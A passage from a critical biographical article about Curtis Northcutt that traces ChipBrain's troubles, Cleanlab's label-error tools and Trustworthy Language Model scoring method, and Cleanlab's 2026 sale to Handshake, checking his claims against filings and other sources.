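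In August 2022 he told Datacast that ChipBrain "didn't work out due to some health issues and other factors". He said his mistake was founding it with people he had not known for long. He also said the experience taught him that his research was worth tens of millions of dollars.

According to ChipBrain's *Financial Statements and Independent Auditors' Report*, dated June 2022, the company had not yet earned any revenue and had lost $976,074 in 2021, mostly on pay. It had raised about $960,000 through crowdfunding and another $718,000 in loans that could convert into shares. Its auditors noted "substantial doubt" about whether it could continue.

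But ChipBrain was still operating. In an offering statement from later in 2022, it reported 13 employees, up from six in its earlier statement, and was still looking for investors. It had appointed a new CTO in November 2021. Its list of directors and officers no longer included Northcutt or Vo, though each still held 24.2% of the votes.

Crowdability's *AI-Powered "Assistant" for Salespeople*, a profile written for small investors, says instead that Northcutt had left ChipBrain to concentrate on another AI startup. It describes ChipBrain as ready to earn revenue after trials with twelve companies. The explanation for his departure fits the dates, since he co-founded Cleanlab in 2021, though sites that present investment deals have a reason to sound optimistic.

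Northcutt's account therefore describes the end of his involvement better than it describes the state of the company in August 2022. He may have left because ChipBrain was struggling, or his leaving may have made its situation worse. ChipBrain had warned investors in its earlier offering statement that losing either its CEO or its CTO could harm the business.

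## Cleanlab from its founding to its sale to Handshake

Cleanlab's three founders wrote a paper together before they started the company. Northcutt told Datacast that the work began in 2018, when he met up with Anish Athalye at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in Sweden. Athalye had just won a best paper award there for exposing flaws in defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Northcutt brought up the errors in MNIST and ImageNet, and proposed a study that became their paper on errors in ten well-known test sets.

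Northcutt begins his account with "That was Anish's idea", but a few sentences later he says he proposed the paper himself. The first remark was probably about labelerrors.com, a website where anyone can look through the errors. Athalye built the site, and the episode's notes list that part of the conversation under the site's name.

The two worked on the project for about two years and published workshop papers before Northcutt recruited Jonas Mueller, who had recently finished a doctorate in machine learning at MIT. Northcutt says Mueller got the paper finished and made them think about what the errors meant for AI outside curated benchmarks.

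Mueller then left Amazon to join the company. He says on his homepage that he co-developed AutoGluon, Amazon's open-source software for choosing and training models automatically, though Northcutt told Datacast that Mueller had built it. The 2020 paper on AutoGluon has seven authors and marks Mueller and one colleague as equal contributors.

After ChipBrain, Northcutt wanted co-founders he knew well. He told Datacast he had known his two Cleanlab co-founders "for over a decade", but if he got to know them at MIT, where he was due to start in autumn 2013, he had known them for nine years at most.

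### A start in autumn 2021

Cleanlab dates its founding to 2021, and other evidence suggests the autumn. *Anish Athalye*, a third-party career profile on The Org, lists Athalye as co-founder and chief technology officer (CTO) from October. In April 2022 Northcutt wrote that Cleanlab was "a few months old" on paper and had quadrupled its staff in the previous six months. The test-set study first appeared in March 2021, so the research preceded the company by at least several months.

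Northcutt was CEO, Athalye CTO and Mueller chief scientist, roles that matched their backgrounds. Athalye was still finishing his doctorate in computer systems in April 2022. His projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had collected more than 30,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. Mueller had published widely on machine learning and had spent four years at Amazon.

Northcutt's work moved away from research. He told Datacast that a founder hires people to do the work, because investors, customers and staff take up most of the day. Hiring was a large part of his job in the first year. Cleanlab interviewed 800 people to build a team of 15, about half of them from MIT.

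### From finding errors to fixing them

Cleanlab charged for software that made errors easier to fix, while the cleanlab package, which found the errors, was free. Northcutt had first released the package in 2017. Version 2.0, released in April 2022, made the code more consistent and added proper documentation so that people other than graduate students could use it and contribute.

A team under Mueller then extended the package beyond finding wrong labels. They added features to flag outliers, such as a photograph of a car in a collection of animals, and to combine the answers of several annotators who had labelled the same example. The second feature also shows which annotators make the most mistakes. The team planned to add support for datasets where the label is a number, and for images where each object has its own label.

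Cleanlab Studio, the paid product, required no coding. A customer uploaded a dataset or connected one from Databricks, a data storage and analysis service, and Studio listed the likely errors, suggested corrections and trained a new model on the corrected data. Northcutt argued that Python alone is a poor tool for fixing data because people need to see the examples and choose what to change. He also told Datacast that the company could publish its algorithms because Studio was valuable enough to sell.

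The founders' research supports the argument for an interface. In the test-set study, reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as wrong, so someone who accepted every suggestion in one click could replace many correct labels with wrong ones. When Northcutt described Studio to Datacast, he emphasised fixing labels in one click more than checking the suggestions.

He also used the test-set study to explain why companies needed the product. In a 2022 talk, transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Cleanlab CEO shows automatic data-cleansing tools* (2023), he said that the field's standard test sets contain "millions of errors". The ten datasets together do contain millions, but nearly all are in QuickDraw, which has about 50 million doodles. ImageNet's validation set, which matters far more to the field, has thousands.

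### The Trustworthy Language Model

By 2023 many companies wanted to use language models, whose false answers are as fluent as their true ones. That year Cleanlab announced its Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which works on top of any language model and scores how far to trust each answer. In a talk for MIT Startup Exchange, a programme that introduces startups to large companies, a Cleanlab speaker showed a correct answer with a high score and an incorrect one with a low score. These two chosen examples illustrate what TLM does but don't show how often it works.

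The method comes from *Quantifying uncertainty in answers from any language model and enhancing their trustworthiness*, a 2024 conference paper. According to Mueller, he and J. Chen are its only authors, so Northcutt led the company that sold the method but did not write the paper.

The score combines two checks. For the first, the system runs the same question through the model several more times, with some randomness, and measures how well the new answers match the original. Because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, a separate, smaller model is used to check whether they contradict each other. For the second check, the system prompts the model with the question and the original answer to rate that answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. These ratings count as 1, 0 and 0.5.

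The final score is a weighted average:

score = *w* × agreement + (1 − *w*) × self-check

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". Asked five more times, it answers "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once, so agreement is roughly 0.8. Asked twice to check its answer, it replies "correct" once and "uncertain" once, which averages 0.75. If *w* is 0.7, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785. This does not mean the answer has a 78.5% chance of being right. To learn how often answers with a given score are right, a company would have to score the model's answers to its own questions and check them against the correct ones.

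The system needs only the model's written replies, so it works with commercial models whose internal workings are secret. It can also improve answers by generating several and returning the one with the highest score. Scoring each answer requires several calls to the model, which takes extra time and computing.

TLM's main weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If the model has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, it will probably repeat "Sydney" each time and then rate that answer as correct. Confident learning has a similar weakness with systematic labelling mistakes. TLM is better at catching guesses, because the model's answer changes each time.

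Cleanlab later applied these checks to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It published a case study of a customer-support agent that used trust scores to block false replies. It also added Expert Guidance, a feature that let non-engineering staff correct an agent in ordinary language. By January 2025, the AI User Conference's speaker biography described Northcutt as head of a company that sold "built-in hallucination detection" to developers. Cleanlab, which had begun by cleaning the data used in models, now mostly advertised ways to check their output.

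### Investors and customers

Cleanlab raised $30 million in total, a figure it announced in 2023 with its Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Its backers included Menlo Ventures, Bain Capital Ventures, TQ Ventures, and the investment arms of Databricks and Samsung. Founders and chief executives of Yahoo, GitHub, MosaicML and Okta also invested as individuals. In his 2026 letter, Northcutt thanked the investor Aaref Hilaly for "believing in us first", and Matt Murphy and his team at Menlo for doing more than their job required.

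The size of the customer base is less clear. In the 2026 letter, Northcutt wrote that "100+ of Fortune-100 companies" used the open-source package, but the Fortune 100 has only 100 companies. This is almost certainly a slip for the Fortune 500, since the company description below the letter and the 2025 speaker biography both have "over 100 of Fortune-500 organizations".

Even the lower figure is hard to interpret. The number in the letter refers to users of the free package, while the company description refers to organisations "trusting" Cleanlab. A company counts as a user if one engineer installs the free software, even if the company is not a customer. The package was downloaded over a million times, but automated systems often download the same software each time they run, so the number of people who downloaded it is probably much smaller.

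In 2022 Northcutt named Google, Tesla, Amazon, Microsoft, Scale and Uber as companies using Cleanlab's technology. He had been an intern at three of them. He did not say which companies paid for it. Cleanlab raised money from venture investors, so it did not have to publish audited accounts, as ChipBrain had because of its crowdfunding. Outsiders therefore cannot compare Cleanlab's claims with its sales.

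The Spanish bank BBVA is a more useful example because Cleanlab described what the bank did. BBVA wanted a model to sort the transactions in its app into categories, but lacked good training data. Several people labelled each batch of new transactions, and the bank used Cleanlab's software to find errors in their labels. This was part of active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label next. The task is close to the problem confident learning was designed for. The account comes from Cleanlab's own sales talk, and companies usually choose successful cases for such talks.

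### The sale to Handshake

Northcutt announced the sale on 28 January 2026. Datasite (2026), which keeps a database of company deals, lists it as completed at an undisclosed price. Without the price, it is impossible to tell whether the investors made money on their $30 million.

*Handshake acqui-hires Cleanlab for data quality*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, calls the deal an acqui-hire, meaning that the buyer mainly wanted the staff. It says Handshake gained Cleanlab's "nine employees and co-founders". It is unclear whether the nine include the three founders, but either way the team had shrunk. Cleanlab's staff page, which was still online in June 2026 but is probably out of date, shows 20 people besides its technical advisor, Isaac Chuang. The page does not show when the others left or whether Handshake offered them jobs.

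Northcutt described a broader deal, which he called a merger, in which Handshake was also acquiring Cleanlab's research and technology in confident learning, data-centric AI (improving AI through its data instead of its models) and the evaluation of language models. Both descriptions can be true, since a company that buys a research team usually wants its methods too. But his message to business customers suggests that the products mattered less than the people. In it, he said the sale would let Cleanlab deal with poor data "at the source", by improving the training of large models, but he did not promise that the paid products would continue.

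He was more specific about the free package, saying it would remain open-source and move to the Apache-2.0 licence, which he described as more permissive. Apache-2.0 allows anyone to change the code and sell it inside a closed product, as long as they keep the required notices. Stricter open-source licences can require a company to publish its changes, which deters some businesses. Cleanlab no longer needed the package to lead customers to a paid version, so it had less to lose by relaxing the terms.

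Northcutt chose Handshake for its supply of workers. AI laboratories pay experts to write and check training examples, and several companies compete to find those experts. He wrote that he learned during the sale process that Handshake's competitors were recruiting through its career network. Handshake had also noticed this and begun serving the laboratories directly. According to Northcutt, that business reached a "100M run rate", presumably in dollars, within seven months. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. He thought Handshake had the workers but lacked a research group that could work with the laboratories, and that Cleanlab could be that group.

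Sacra gives a similar explanation. Laboratories once bought large amounts of cheap labelling, but now want smaller amounts from experts in fields such as law, medicine and mathematics. When each label is expensive, a bad batch costs more, so a supplier that can detect errors has an advantage.

Northcutt wrote of "20 million pre-vetted fellows" on Handshake's network. But Handshake's job advertisement *AI PhD Student Researcher* (2026) gives the same number for all the "knowledge workers" on the network, which also serves people looking for internships and ordinary jobs. Most of these 20 million people have presumably never trained an AI system.

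Handshake was also growing because of its competitors' troubles. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* reports that OpenAI and Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta bought a minority stake in it, and that Mercor suffered a data breach in March 2026. The breach came after the Cleanlab deal, so any later growth is weak evidence that buying Cleanlab worked.

### Northcutt's work at Handshake

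Northcutt works in Handshake's AI research group, but no dated source gives his title. The latest dated evidence that he was Cleanlab's CEO is his letter of January 2026. The staff page from June 2026 lists him only as a co-founder. That page is unreliable for current jobs, because it still lists Mueller as Cleanlab's chief scientist, although he now describes himself as Director, AI Research at Handshake.

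The clearest sign of Northcutt's work since the sale is a post from 27 May 2026, which Handshake shared on X. He congratulated Athalye and Mueller on co-chairing a workshop track at CAIS, a new Association for Computing Machinery conference, and wrote that "we" had presented two pieces of Handshake AI research there. All three founders were evidently still working together four months after the sale. The post does not show who led the research or whether Northcutt was an author.

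The workshop covered agent testing and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings, such as a copy of an office computer system, where a model attempts a task and receives a score. The subject is related to Northcutt's earlier research on noisy labels. If the scoring program accepts a bad solution, the model learns that the solution was good, much as it would from a wrong label. According to Sacra's note on the deal, Handshake said the Cleanlab team would strengthen its work on such environments, evaluations, AI safety and specifying data for the leading laboratories.

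### Northcutt's views on AI and data

Northcutt believes that AI should help people do more for themselves, and that bad data is the main obstacle. In 2022 he wrote that AI could empower humanity more than any earlier technology, but that its algorithms assume perfect labels and real data are messy. He compared a model to someone learning English from a teacher who gives the wrong word for one picture in ten. Cleanlab, he wrote, lets the learner remove the teacher's mistakes. He hoped doctors would one day trust a model's diagnoses because it had learned from clean data.

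He had a commercial reason to say this, and his proposed remedy changed with what he was selling. In 2022 he proposed cleaning the data a company already had, and with TLM he proposed checking a model's answers. In 2026, when he joined a supplier of training data, he told customers that unreliability was their biggest problem with AI and was "only getting worse", and that better training data would address it. The commercial motive does not make him insincere, since he had worked on wrong labels for years before he had anything to sell, and the three remedies can be used together.

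Clean data alone cannot make a model reliable. A language model trained only on true sentences can still produce a made-up answer to a question those sentences don't cover. A diagnostic model trained with perfect labels can fail at a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in its training data. TLM was useful partly because good training data does not prevent every false answer.

Some of his supporting claims were also too broad. He wrote that bad data costs US businesses $3.1 trillion a year, which would be about 12% of the country's economic output in 2022. Cleanlab's software could have prevented only a small part of any such loss, because much bad business data has nothing to do with machine learning.

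He made a similar leap about misinformation. He complained to Datacast that Twitter recommended celebrity gossip when he wanted information that would help him in his work, and he presented Cleanlab's correction of datasets as part of the answer. But he also said that Twitter knew what interested him and chose posts that brought in advertising revenue instead. If so, correcting Twitter's labels would not have changed what he saw.
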